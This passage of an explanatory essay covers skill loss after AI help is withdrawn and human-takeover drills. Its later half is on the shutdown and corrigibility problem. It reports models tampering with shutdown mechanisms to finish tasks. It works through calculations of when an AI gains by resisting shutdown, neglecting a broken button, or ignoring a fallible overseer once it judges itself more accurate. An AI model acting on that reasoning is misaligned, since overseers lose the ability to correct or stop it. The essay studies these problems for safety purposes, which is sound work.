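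Mercedes now intends to skip Level 3. Jörg Burzer, its technology chief, expects Level 4 cars to go into production only after 2030, according to 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). Meanwhile, the company is testing a robotaxi in Abu Dhabi with the Chinese firm Momenta.

Regulators are still preparing for both levels. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems on 24 June 2026. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). According to the record of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must present a documented argument that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, test it in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and keep monitoring it after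 sale.

China plans to build on these rules with mandatory national standards for Levels 3 and 4. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), the standards will also strengthen user training and information to prevent misuse. Training could teach Level 3 drivers to look around before they grab the wheel, but they would still need those seconds to take in traffic they have not been watching.

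At Level 4, safety no longer depends on the driver's readiness, because the car has to reach a safe stop without help. Companies can then sell rides to people who have never learnt to drive. If such a car stops and cannot continue, its passengers cannot take over, so somebody else has to come and move it.

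## Unaided work after AI help is withdrawn

People in clinics, schools and offices that use AI can lose a skill, as a doctor might, or never learn it, as a student might. An organisation that wants its staff to be able to take work back from an AI system needs a capability threshold, and the obvious way to test whether they meet it is to switch the AI off and see how they do.

Researchers have studied how doctors, schoolchildren, programmers and paid volunteers work without AI after using it. The studies of doctors concern an established skill, but the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI. The randomised experiments mostly concern people who were learning or practising a skill, so they are better evidence about failing to learn a skill than about losing one.

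### Experienced doctors in Poland and Norway

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Four Polish clinics introduced such a tool at the end of 2021, and it was on or off depending on the date. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before and 22.4% (145 of 648) after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

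Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for such differences, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period. They could not adjust for how long the doctors spent looking, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important omission. The clinics also seem to have become much busier. Counting procedures with and without AI, the study includes 795 colonoscopies from the earlier period and 1,382 from the later one, even though it excludes each clinic's first 100 with the new tool. Doctors with more patients may have spent less time on each. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and other trends as possible explanations.

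The Hospitalist reports that the decline was greater in clinics with higher starting rates, which surprised the researchers. Some of this could be chance, because a clinic that has an unusually good three months tends to do worse in the next three.

If the tool did cause the decline, the doctors had probably changed how they searched rather than lost the ability to see adenomas. They still did 47% of their procedures without AI, and with that much practice, skill falls by only about 1% in three months in the earlier model of skill decay. The detection rate fell by a fifth. The model's parameters are invented, but a fifth is a lot to forget in three months after 28 years of practice. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved less across colonoscopy videos when an AI tool was marking them. A doctor who has got used to alerts may keep searching less widely without them.

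*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then after it was permanently withdrawn. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first and last periods.

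Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the doctors there were still using AI on other days. That would be encouraging for handback, because experienced doctors could return to their old standard without retraining. But the trial was not randomised, and its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss. The doctors in the trial used AI for a few hundred procedures at most, so nobody knows whether they would recover as easily after ten years of using it.

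### Taking the assistant away without warning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments that gave some participants an AI assistant and then removed it. In the first, American volunteers worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everyone then got three more problems to solve without AI.

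| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided after using AI | Solved unaided without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach three by copying the AI's answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with the assistant. The second experiment gives a better estimate for fractions, a gap of 6 percentage points rather than 17, because the researchers excluded people based on an unaided test at the start.

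Some of the remaining gap arose because participants were unwilling to try. They could skip problems, and their pay did not depend on their answers. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, and the control group solved about 83%. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison. People whose jobs depended on the result would presumably skip fewer problems.

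The control group had just practised on similar problems, whereas many AI users had copied the answers. This is a more likely explanation for the difference than volunteers forgetting fractions in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so the difference might have disappeared by the next day, or might have grown if people had used the assistant daily for a year.

### Learning something new with AI

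The school experiment Heydari recounts tested a new skill over a longer period. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute maths sessions, some students practised with a plain chatbot, others with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and the rest without AI.

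KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, then scored 17% worse on a test. Students with a hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems but did about as well on the test as those who had worked alone. Since both versions used the same model, this is good evidence that the way an assistant gives help affects what people learn. The results also show that assisted work is a poor guide to unaided ability, since solving more than twice as many practice problems led to no gain on the test. An organisation also cannot rely on asking people whether they are ready to take over. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who had used AI, even high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

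Experienced professionals can have the same trouble with new material. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years, to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. That group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and it scored 17% lower on a quiz taken afterwards without AI. Engineer's Codex reports that the biggest gap was in debugging, which people need to catch an AI system's mistakes.

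The study was small and covered only one library, and its assistant ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have far surpassed. A better assistant would probably have saved the developers more time, but it would also have left them fewer errors to work through. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learnt by working through errors.

### Asking for explanations or asking for answers

Other trials have found that AI helps people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports that, in a trial with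 274 people, hints written by ChatGPT improved maths learning compared with no help.

In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with an AI tool later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without one. However, the study was retrospective and compared only six doctors.

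People seem to learn more when they ask AI for explanations than when they ask for finished work. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, the gains were concentrated among participants who used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains once it was withdrawn. Shen and Tamkin sorted their AI users into six patterns of use. Average quiz scores were between 65% and 86% for the three patterns that involved more thinking, such as generating code and then working to understand it, and between 24% and 39% for the other three.

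However, participants chose how to use the AI, so these comparisons may partly reflect existing differences between them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that Shen and Tamkin's randomisation supports the average effect of AI access but not the contrast between patterns of use. In the second fractions experiment, people who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. But people who had the assistant and ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the control group, although neither group had used AI. Those who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated, and hint-seekers may have differed from answer-seekers in the same way.

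The Turkish experiment is stronger evidence here because the researchers, not the students, decided who would get hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), which used logic puzzles, reports that participants' average reward rate rose by 1.95 without AI, by 1.66 when asking for AI help carried a large penalty and by 1.32 when the penalty was small. The difference between the small-penalty and no-AI conditions was not statistically significant by the usual standard. If the difference is real, an employer could preserve some of its workers' practice by making AI help slightly inconvenient.

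### Doing the work and supervising it

Losing an unaided skill may be acceptable if results with AI are better. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of 8 percentage points. Suppose that using AI also lowered unaided detection by 6 points, as the Polish figures suggest. A clinic would still find adenomas in more patients overall if it used AI in more than about 43% of procedures. But Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may have already made unaided doctors worse in some of those trials, in which case the true gain is smaller.

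Heydari argues more optimistically that people who delegate a task may get better at overseeing it even as they get worse at doing it, because the two require different abilities. Heydari also suggests that people who first do the work and review the AI's output may develop the judgement to delegate more later, whereas delegating nearly everything from the start could prevent them from developing it.

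Heydari's claim rests on argument rather than measurement, and the coding trial is evidence against it for people who are new to a subject. The AI users in that trial fell furthest behind in debugging, which is a large part of supervising AI-written code. The claim is more plausible for people who already know the work well.

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, argues that people can safely let many skills go. A doctor, for example, need not calculate every risk score by hand. But people must keep the ability to judge delegated work, challenge it and stop delegating if the dependence becomes harmful. The ability to stop is the most demanding of these because, as Yao observes, refusing the AI is of little use to people who can do nothing afterwards.

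Before taking work back from an AI, people therefore need to be able to do it themselves as well as supervise it. Heydari proposes separate tests: taking the AI away, planting errors for people to find, and measuring how quickly lost skill returns. Suppose a claims manager catches 90% of planted errors but decides only 40% of claims correctly without the AI. She can tell when to switch the system off but cannot do its work. If two weeks of practice raised her score to 80%, her employer would know how long it needed to cover for her.

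The ability to supervise AI also has to be maintained. Wu, Ziems and colleagues argue in *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) that employers must give people enough real review work and enough experience of AI failures. They add that the routine tasks easiest to hand to AI are often the ones through which junior staff develop judgement. Where real failures are rare, employers will probably have to introduce some deliberately.

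### Running for 72 hours without AI

Testing individual doctors does not show whether their hospital could manage without AI, because doctors also depend on one another and on shared records and schedules. One proposal would have an institution prove that it can operate under stress for 72 hours with its current staff and only its non-AI tools.

A chemical plant, for example, already has a fallback state. Its emergency systems respond to dangerous pressure, heat or gas leaks without AI, and can bring equipment to a safe condition within seconds. The 72-hour test is harder to pass because people have to keep the plant running.

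The plant first needs written triggers for taking control away from the AI. These might include corrupted sensor data, settings that swing back and forth after the AI changes them, or pressure approaching the emergency limit. Operators should also be able to act when the AI's advice conflicts with what they can see. Any one trigger is enough for them to switch the AI off or restrict it to giving advice.

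Next, the plant specifies who makes each decision. The operator at the console can declare an AI emergency without waiting for a specialist. The shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off and whether to shut the unit down. Security staff investigate the fault but cannot veto an urgent safety decision. The exit therefore doesn't depend on the consent of the team that runs the AI, which may be reluctant to admit a failure.

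The plant also sets a target for how quickly operators must establish safe manual control. For example, they must be able to hold the unit steady within prescribed limits 30 minutes after losing the AI. The plant then runs drills to test whether they can.

In a hypothetical tabletop exercise, staff talk through an emergency involving a high-pressure distillation column. For three years, an AI system has chosen the column's settings and sorted its alarms. Output is up, and managers credit the system with fewer near misses. Then it begins to recommend more aggressive settings, the column starts to oscillate, and the security team notices suspicious activity in the AI software. The operators switch the AI off and leave the emergency systems armed.

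When the AI is withdrawn, the operators lose their dashboard, and alarms that the AI used to filter arrive all at once. Newer operators are unsure of the normal settings, and one realises that his only experience of running the column without the AI is from training slides. Coordination with neighbouring units slows down because the AI used to synchronise them. The team expected to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes, but as they work through the steps they see that it would take much longer. Neither the AI nor the team now controls the column, which illustrates Chin and colleagues' point that people can lose control without an AI gaining it.

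Switching the AI back on should also take several steps. Engineers find the cause of the failure and check the data and the model. The AI then returns in advisory mode, making recommendations while people continue to run the column. For a trial period, managers compare its choices with the operators' and check whether the operators can correctly disagree with it. This gives the operators extra practice and the managers evidence about both the AI and the operators. Managers losing money every day will be tempted to cut the trial short, so they should set its length beforehand.

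Passing the test would be good evidence that the plant could survive a short outage, but weaker evidence about a long one, because staff can postpone maintenance and planning for three days but not for three months. A plant could also pass by scheduling its most experienced operators, whose skills may disappear when they retire, as Bainbridge warned. The plant should therefore record how many of its staff have taken part and hold some drills without notice.

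### What the drills cost

A drill reduces production and takes staff time. Suppose, using invented figures, that the AI earns the plant an extra €20,000 a day and a 72-hour drill requires €40,000 of additional staffing. The drill then costs €100,000. If practice would save €2 million in a real outage, a yearly drill pays for itself when the chance of such an outage is above 5% a year. For a plant with a lower risk, a simulator may be better because it doesn't reduce production. Drills can also cause accidents, so a sensible plant would start with tabletop exercises and simulators, then try a single shift on one unit before a three-day drill.

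In a hospital, switching off the AI for a drill would put some patients at risk. If the 8-point gain in the review of 44 trials is right, a clinic that did this for 100 colonoscopies would expect to find adenomas in about eight fewer patients. That is a serious drawback for a drill, though patients face the same risk whenever the tool breaks down.

For some work, there is an easier way to practise than a full drill. Heydari mentions *human-first* trials, in which people give their own answer before they see the AI's. A radiologist could read a scan and record her findings before looking at the AI's marks. The patient still benefits from the AI, and the hospital gets a regular record of her unaided performance. This takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save, and it would not teach her what to do when the scheduling system fails as well, so the hospital would still need an occasional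 full drill.

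## When an AI has reason to accept human correction

When the operators in the tabletop exercise switched off the AI that ran their column, it stayed off. An AI agent that can plan, write code and send messages may be able to prevent a shutdown, for example by disabling the switch or talking the person in charge out of using it. People can then take back control only if the AI goes along with it, so the delegate's consent becomes part of the exit condition, as the president's did for US national emergencies.

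An AI can resist shutdown without a survival instinct, because staying on helps it complete almost any task. An AI told to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so once it is off. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which proposes a way to test how AI models respond to shutdown requests, cites experiments in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

### The requirements of corrigibility

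Corrigibility is alignment researchers' term for an AI system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015) sets four minimum requirements for it. The system must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tell the programmers. It must preserve their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

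Later definitions are often narrower. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Elliott Thornley's version, as summarised in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), requires even less. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, and must not try to prevent or cause the pressing. This version does not require the agent to repair the button or pass the shutdown behaviour on to new systems. Both tasks matter in a delegation that lasts for years, because buttons break and an AI that runs a growing operation will keep adding systems to it.

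Soares and colleagues think it is a mistake to penalise the AI for deceiving people or blocking the button. An AI that still gained from misleading its programmers would have a reason to search for methods that the penalty's definition of deception had missed. The researchers would rather build an AI that has nothing to gain from such a search.

### Why an indifferent agent lets the button break

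Soares and colleagues study a simple case in which an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. One score measures its normal work and another measures how well it shuts down. If normal work would earn 100 and a proper shutdown 0, the agent would gain by keeping people away from the button. If a shutdown would earn 200 instead, the agent would gain by getting them to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting both scores at 100 removes both incentives, but only until the work goes better or worse than expected.

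*Utility indifference*, a technique that their co-author Stuart Armstrong had proposed, keeps the two cases level by adding a correction to the shutdown score:

correction = expected work score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody does

Whatever the agent does first, it now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. So it will not give up anything to make a press more or less likely, and it shuts down when someone presses the button.

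The correction also removes any reason for the agent to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose the job earns 100 points, or 99 if the agent makes the machines obey the button. The table uses invented numbers to show how the agent would compare its options.

| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore the button |
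|---|---|---|
| Work score if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the shutdown code to gain one point because the correction fully compensates it for the runaway machinery. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent would make the same choice no matter how small the gain or how great the harm. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs, so it takes bad gambles.

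The version with the correction also misjudges gambles, because the agent plans as though the button will never be pressed. Suppose the agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, an average of 5. It can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values the gamble at 10. An agent like this might arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

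The neglected button is the bigger worry for someone who wants control back after ten years. The agent never resists, but each upgrade made without accounting for the button, to save a little effort, reduces how much of the operation the button controls.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes making the AI uncertain about what the human wants, rather than indifferent to the button. The AI can then learn something useful from the human's decision to press it.

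The AI in the model aims to do what is best for the human but does not know exactly what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. It can act at once, which is worth the average of U over everything it thinks possible. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or switch the AI off.

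Suppose she always judges correctly. She allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so an AI that waits gets the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. Waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that a rational decision-maker never expects to lose by getting free information before choosing.

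The argument works only if her decision depends on how good the action is. If she pressed the switch at random, the AI would learn nothing from it and would do at least as well by deciding for itself. The AI also has nothing to learn if it is already certain of U, and it then does worse by waiting for anyone who might overrule it wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

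They also work out how the AI's uncertainty and the human's mistakes trade off when the AI's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The AI's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

σ²·R − |μ|·C

Here R measures how strongly her chance of allowing the action rises with its true value, and C is the chance that she overrules the AI's best guess. Long delegation could reduce the first term because the AI learns more about what she wants, which lowers σ², and she loses touch with the work, which lowers R.

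*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief the AI might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the human communicate her preferences, which the AI uses to estimate what she wants. If she is fallible, the AI leaves its switch alone only if it remains uncertain about what she wants. Even then, uncertainty isn't enough if she errs too often.

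### How many human mistakes the AI can tolerate

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability p and −10 otherwise. (This p is unrelated to the practice share in the earlier model of skill decay.) She misjudges good and bad proposals equally often, with probability e. Acting at once yields

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

If the AI waits, it earns 10 when the action is good and she allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she allows it anyway:

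10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

When p is above one half, acting is better for the AI than switching itself off, and waiting is better than acting if e is below 1 − p. Waiting and acting are equal if e is 1 − p. When p is below one half, switching off is better than acting, and waiting is better than switching off if e is below p.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Highest human error rate at which waiting is no worse than acting |
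|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Suppose a human who errs 10% of the time tells the AI to stop. If the AI thought its action was 70% likely to be good, it should now think it only 21% likely, so it has good reason to obey. If it began at 95%, the order lowers its estimate to 68%, and it still expects the human to benefit if it goes ahead.

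To meet the condition for correcting the AI, the human overseer must be right more often than the AI expects its own plan to be right. Someone who is right 90% of the time passes when the AI gives its plan a 70% chance of being right, but fails when that estimate reaches 95%, even though her accuracy has not changed. The AI also judges whether she meets this condition, using its own estimates of both numbers. If it seldom waits for her decision, she has few chances to show that it has underestimated her.

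Delegation can make the condition harder to meet by both reducing the AI's doubt and raising the human's error rate. Suppose the AI starts at p = 0.7 and its doubt, 1 − p, shrinks by a fifth every year, while the human's error rate starts at 5% and rises by two percentage points a year as she loses practice. The two-point rise is a guess, because the experiments on work after AI help ends provide no such yearly rate. Under these assumptions, the AI stops gaining from deference after a little less than four years. This would take about eight years if only the AI changed, and twelve and a half if only the human did.

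However, an AI will be surer about some actions than others. Suppose 90% of its actions are routine and 99% likely to be good, while the rest are hard cases and only 60% likely to be. On average its actions are about 95% likely to be good, but in the hard cases it still gains by consulting someone who errs less than 40% of the time. So an AI that can tell which cases are hard may keep consulting people about them for a long time. The drawback, which Bainbridge described in industrial plants, is that people who get only the hardest cases have had little practice on the easy ones.

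Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. In their formula, someone who errs 5% of the time when the stakes are 10 would err about 43% of the time when the stakes are 1. This assumption is reasonable for a person who knows the work, but it may overestimate someone who has lost practice, because the most important decisions can also be the least familiar, as they were on Air France flight 447.

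### An AI that has learnt all it can

If p and e are right, the AI in this example serves the human better by ignoring her once she errs too often. The AI has reason to defer because p or e may be wrong. An AI that puts p at 0.95 when only 70% of such actions are good will not wait for a human who errs 10% of the time. It then earns an average of 4 by acting, when it would have earned 6 by waiting.

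The game also lets the AI learn what the human wants only by seeing whether she presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If the AI had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it could from them, and then decide by itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another co-author of the 2015 paper on corrigibility, turned this into a general objection, known as *fully updated deference*. *Updated deference*, an article on the forum LessWrong, explains that an AI uncertain about its ideal goal may do better by watching people and learning the goal for itself than by letting them shut it down because they know something about the goal that it does not. Once it has learnt everything it can, it has no further reason to defer.

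In the worked example, suppose that the AI learns from watching the human to judge actions with an error rate of 2%, while she errs 10% of the time. With p at 0.7, the AI earns 7 − 0.2 = 6.8 by relying on its own judgement and 6 by waiting for hers, so it had reason to defer to her only while it was still learning.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, leads the Berkeley group that has done most to promote this approach. Supporters of the approach can reply that an AI that has correctly learnt what people want does not need correction. This is true if the AI started with the right range of possible goals and learnt from the right evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates what could go wrong otherwise, through the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Because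 it is unsure which colour people prefer, it has a reason to listen to them about that, but no similar reason to listen when they object to the paperclips.

Soares and colleagues had made much the same point with an agent whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfied people more, but would be expected to resist anyone who tried to stop the drugging by turning it off. In both examples the AI is uncertain, as the off-switch game requires, but about the wrong thing.

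### Wrong models and private information

Ryan Carey made this objection more precise in 2018 with small formal examples in which programmers had misdescribed what people might want. An order to shut down is useful to the AI only if its model treats the order as evidence about which actions are good, and Carey showed that the programmers' mistakes can remove the incentive to obey. He argued that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as engineers having correctly built one small module that they can check, rather than on the AI's whole account of human preferences being right.

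A wrong model of the human's competence can do similar damage. Suppose the programmers tell the AI that she errs 20% of the time when she actually errs 2%. With p at 0.9, the AI calculates an expected payoff of 7 from waiting and 8 from acting, so it acts. With the correct error rate, the expected payoff from waiting would have been 8.8. She would regain control if she could show how accurate she is, but the AI has no reason to consult her.

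An overconfident AI is hard to correct, so designers could make it more uncertain than the evidence warrants to get it to defer more. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but eventually less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

Even a human who reasons perfectly may not know enough to make the right decision. In 2024, Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani and colleagues introduced the *partially observable off-switch game*, in which the AI and the human each see things the other does not. They found that an AI acting in the human's interest should sometimes avoid shutdown, even when that human is perfectly rational.

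For example, an AI running a chemical plant might have readings from a hundred sensors, while the operator has one pressure gauge. It shows the pressure rising, so she reasonably wants to stop the plant. The AI knows from the other sensors that stopping now would raise the pressure further. Her chance of error is high because she cannot see those readings, and practice at reasoning would not lower it. Delegation tends to widen this gap in information, since the AI is present whenever the plant is running and she may not be.

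Better communication, such as telling the operator more, helps her and the AI do better together. But Garber, Subramani and colleagues also found that adding limited communication can lead the AI to defer less. For example, the AI might have been waiting for the operator's decision because she knew about tomorrow's deliveries. Once she can send it the delivery schedule, it no longer needs to wait. This is another case of fully updated deference, in which the operator herself provides the information the AI lacked.

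### What obedience costs and what it buys

Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2017 that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that works out what they want can do better for them than one that follows their orders to the letter.

Suppose p is 0.95 and the human errs 15% of the time. Always waiting for her approval yields an average of 8 points per action, while acting at once yields 9. Over a thousand actions, waiting would lose about 1,000 points, entirely because of her mistakes.

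But obedience also limits the damage if the AI is badly wrong. If only 20% of the actions it is so confident about are good, acting yields −6, whereas waiting yields 0.5 because she stops most of the bad ones. With these numbers, obedience is better on balance if the chance that the AI is this wrong exceeds about 13%. If 70% of the actions are good instead, the chance that the AI is wrong to that degree has to exceed 40%.

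Milli and colleagues also studied robots with mistaken models of what people care about, and looked for ways a robot could detect such mistakes. They suggested a middle course in which robots decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side of obedience. This is a good approach for a robot that can recognise when its model is failing, but it helps less when the robot can't detect the error, because its estimate of p already includes all its doubts. People outside the AI therefore have to make the calculation about the 13% and decide how the AI should behave before they give it control.

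### Accepting shutdown whatever the human's competence

Several proposals therefore try to make an AI accept shutdown regardless of how well the human judges. They differ in whether the AI must only refrain from resisting or must also keep the shutdown mechanism working.

Thornley's proposal relies on *incomplete preferences*. Someone who cannot choose between two careers usually still cannot choose if one of them offers an extra €10 a year. This means she does not regard them as exactly equal, since even a tiny bonus would break a tie. Thornley wants agents that similarly lack a preference between running for a shorter time and running for a longer one. When running times are the same, the agent prefers the outcome with better work, so it is still useful. But it will not give up anything to delay its shutdown, even if a longer run would let it do more.

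Thornley and colleagues have trained small agents in simple grid worlds to behave this way, by reducing their reward when they kept choosing the same running time. The agent's restraint does not depend on e, which is a big advantage over the off-switch game when people are losing their skills. However, an agent that will not use resources to change when it shuts down has no obvious reason to use them to repair the button either. Thornley's requirements do not include repairing the button, so somebody else has to maintain it.

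Aran Nayebi's 2025 proposal does require this. It gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch accessible, being truthful, avoiding large side effects, and doing the task itself. The task can never outweigh deference or access to the switch, however valuable it is. In the building-site example, the agent would give up its one point to make the machines obey.

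Nayebi proves that this works in the partially observable off-switch game, and extends the result to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. If what the agent has learnt contains small errors, the guarantee limits the probability of a violation but doesn't rule one out. The guarantee also depends on the five objectives being defined and trained well enough, which becomes the practical difficulty. An agent built this way would still wait for the human who errs 15% of the time, and would lose a point per action by doing so.

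AI companies have written similar priorities in ordinary language. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current period of AI development. Claude may object to instructions and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist correction or shutdown. Anthropic wants this commitment to hold even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning, which directly addresses the problem of a rising p. Anthropic accepts that it may sometimes lose something valuable this way, and it expects to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows.

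Microsoft published a draft code for its own models on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that models must not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people, and that neither users nor the businesses that deploy the models can override this rule. A model that delegates work to other AI systems must hold them to at least the same safety limits, and those systems must also obey shutdown instructions. Soares and colleagues wanted the same from successor systems, but utility indifference could not provide it. Microsoft plans to revise the draft after a public consultation and use it to guide development from 2027.

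These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which is weak evidence of how the models will behave halfway through a long task. *ShutdownMod* offers a way to test this by replaying recorded tasks and inserting shutdown requests at different points. Researchers can use recent tasks, which helps because the fixed scenarios of older tests can leak into training data. A model that was trained on a test might pass it without behaving the same way elsewhere.

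Accepting every order to stop would sometimes be dangerous, for example if a toddler gave the order to a self-driving car on a motorway, or a thief with a stolen password gave it to a hospital's AI. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* therefore makes the shutdown requirement depend on the circumstances. It also allows an agent to encourage people to shut it down if its own actions would lead to catastrophe, which Thornley's version forbids. This could help people who no longer know the work well enough to notice the danger, though Soares and colleagues feared that agents with a reason to seek shutdown might cause harm to get themselves shut down.

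Whether people can correct an AI depends largely on how designers define the circumstances in which it must accept correction. People can check and satisfy a condition such as "the order comes from the shift supervisor and the vehicle is stationary." If the condition were "the person giving the order understands the situation," the AI would again be judging human competence, and people who had lost practice could fail the test, as they would in the off-switch game.

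### When nobody can do the work after the AI stops

Even the most cooperative AI may be hard to stop safely. Soares and colleagues ask what an AI should do if it receives a shutdown signal while constructing a building. If it immediately lets go of the heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down what it has built, parts of the AI have to keep running for hours or days. They regard defining a safe shutdown as a difficult problem in its own right. The AI needs a fallback state, to use the term applied to cars, and it may not have a good one when the building is half-finished.

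Stopping an AI safely also doesn't restore the work it was doing. Suppose the AI at the insurer that dismissed its claims staff starts to reject valid claims worth €50,000 a day, and that switching it off would halt all payments, at a cost of €200,000 a day. The AI would shut down immediately if told to, but a manager who compares the two figures will leave it on. If the staff were still there and handing the work back to them cost €20,000 a day, she would switch it off. This is Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, with a cost of intervention that has risen while the agent was in charge.

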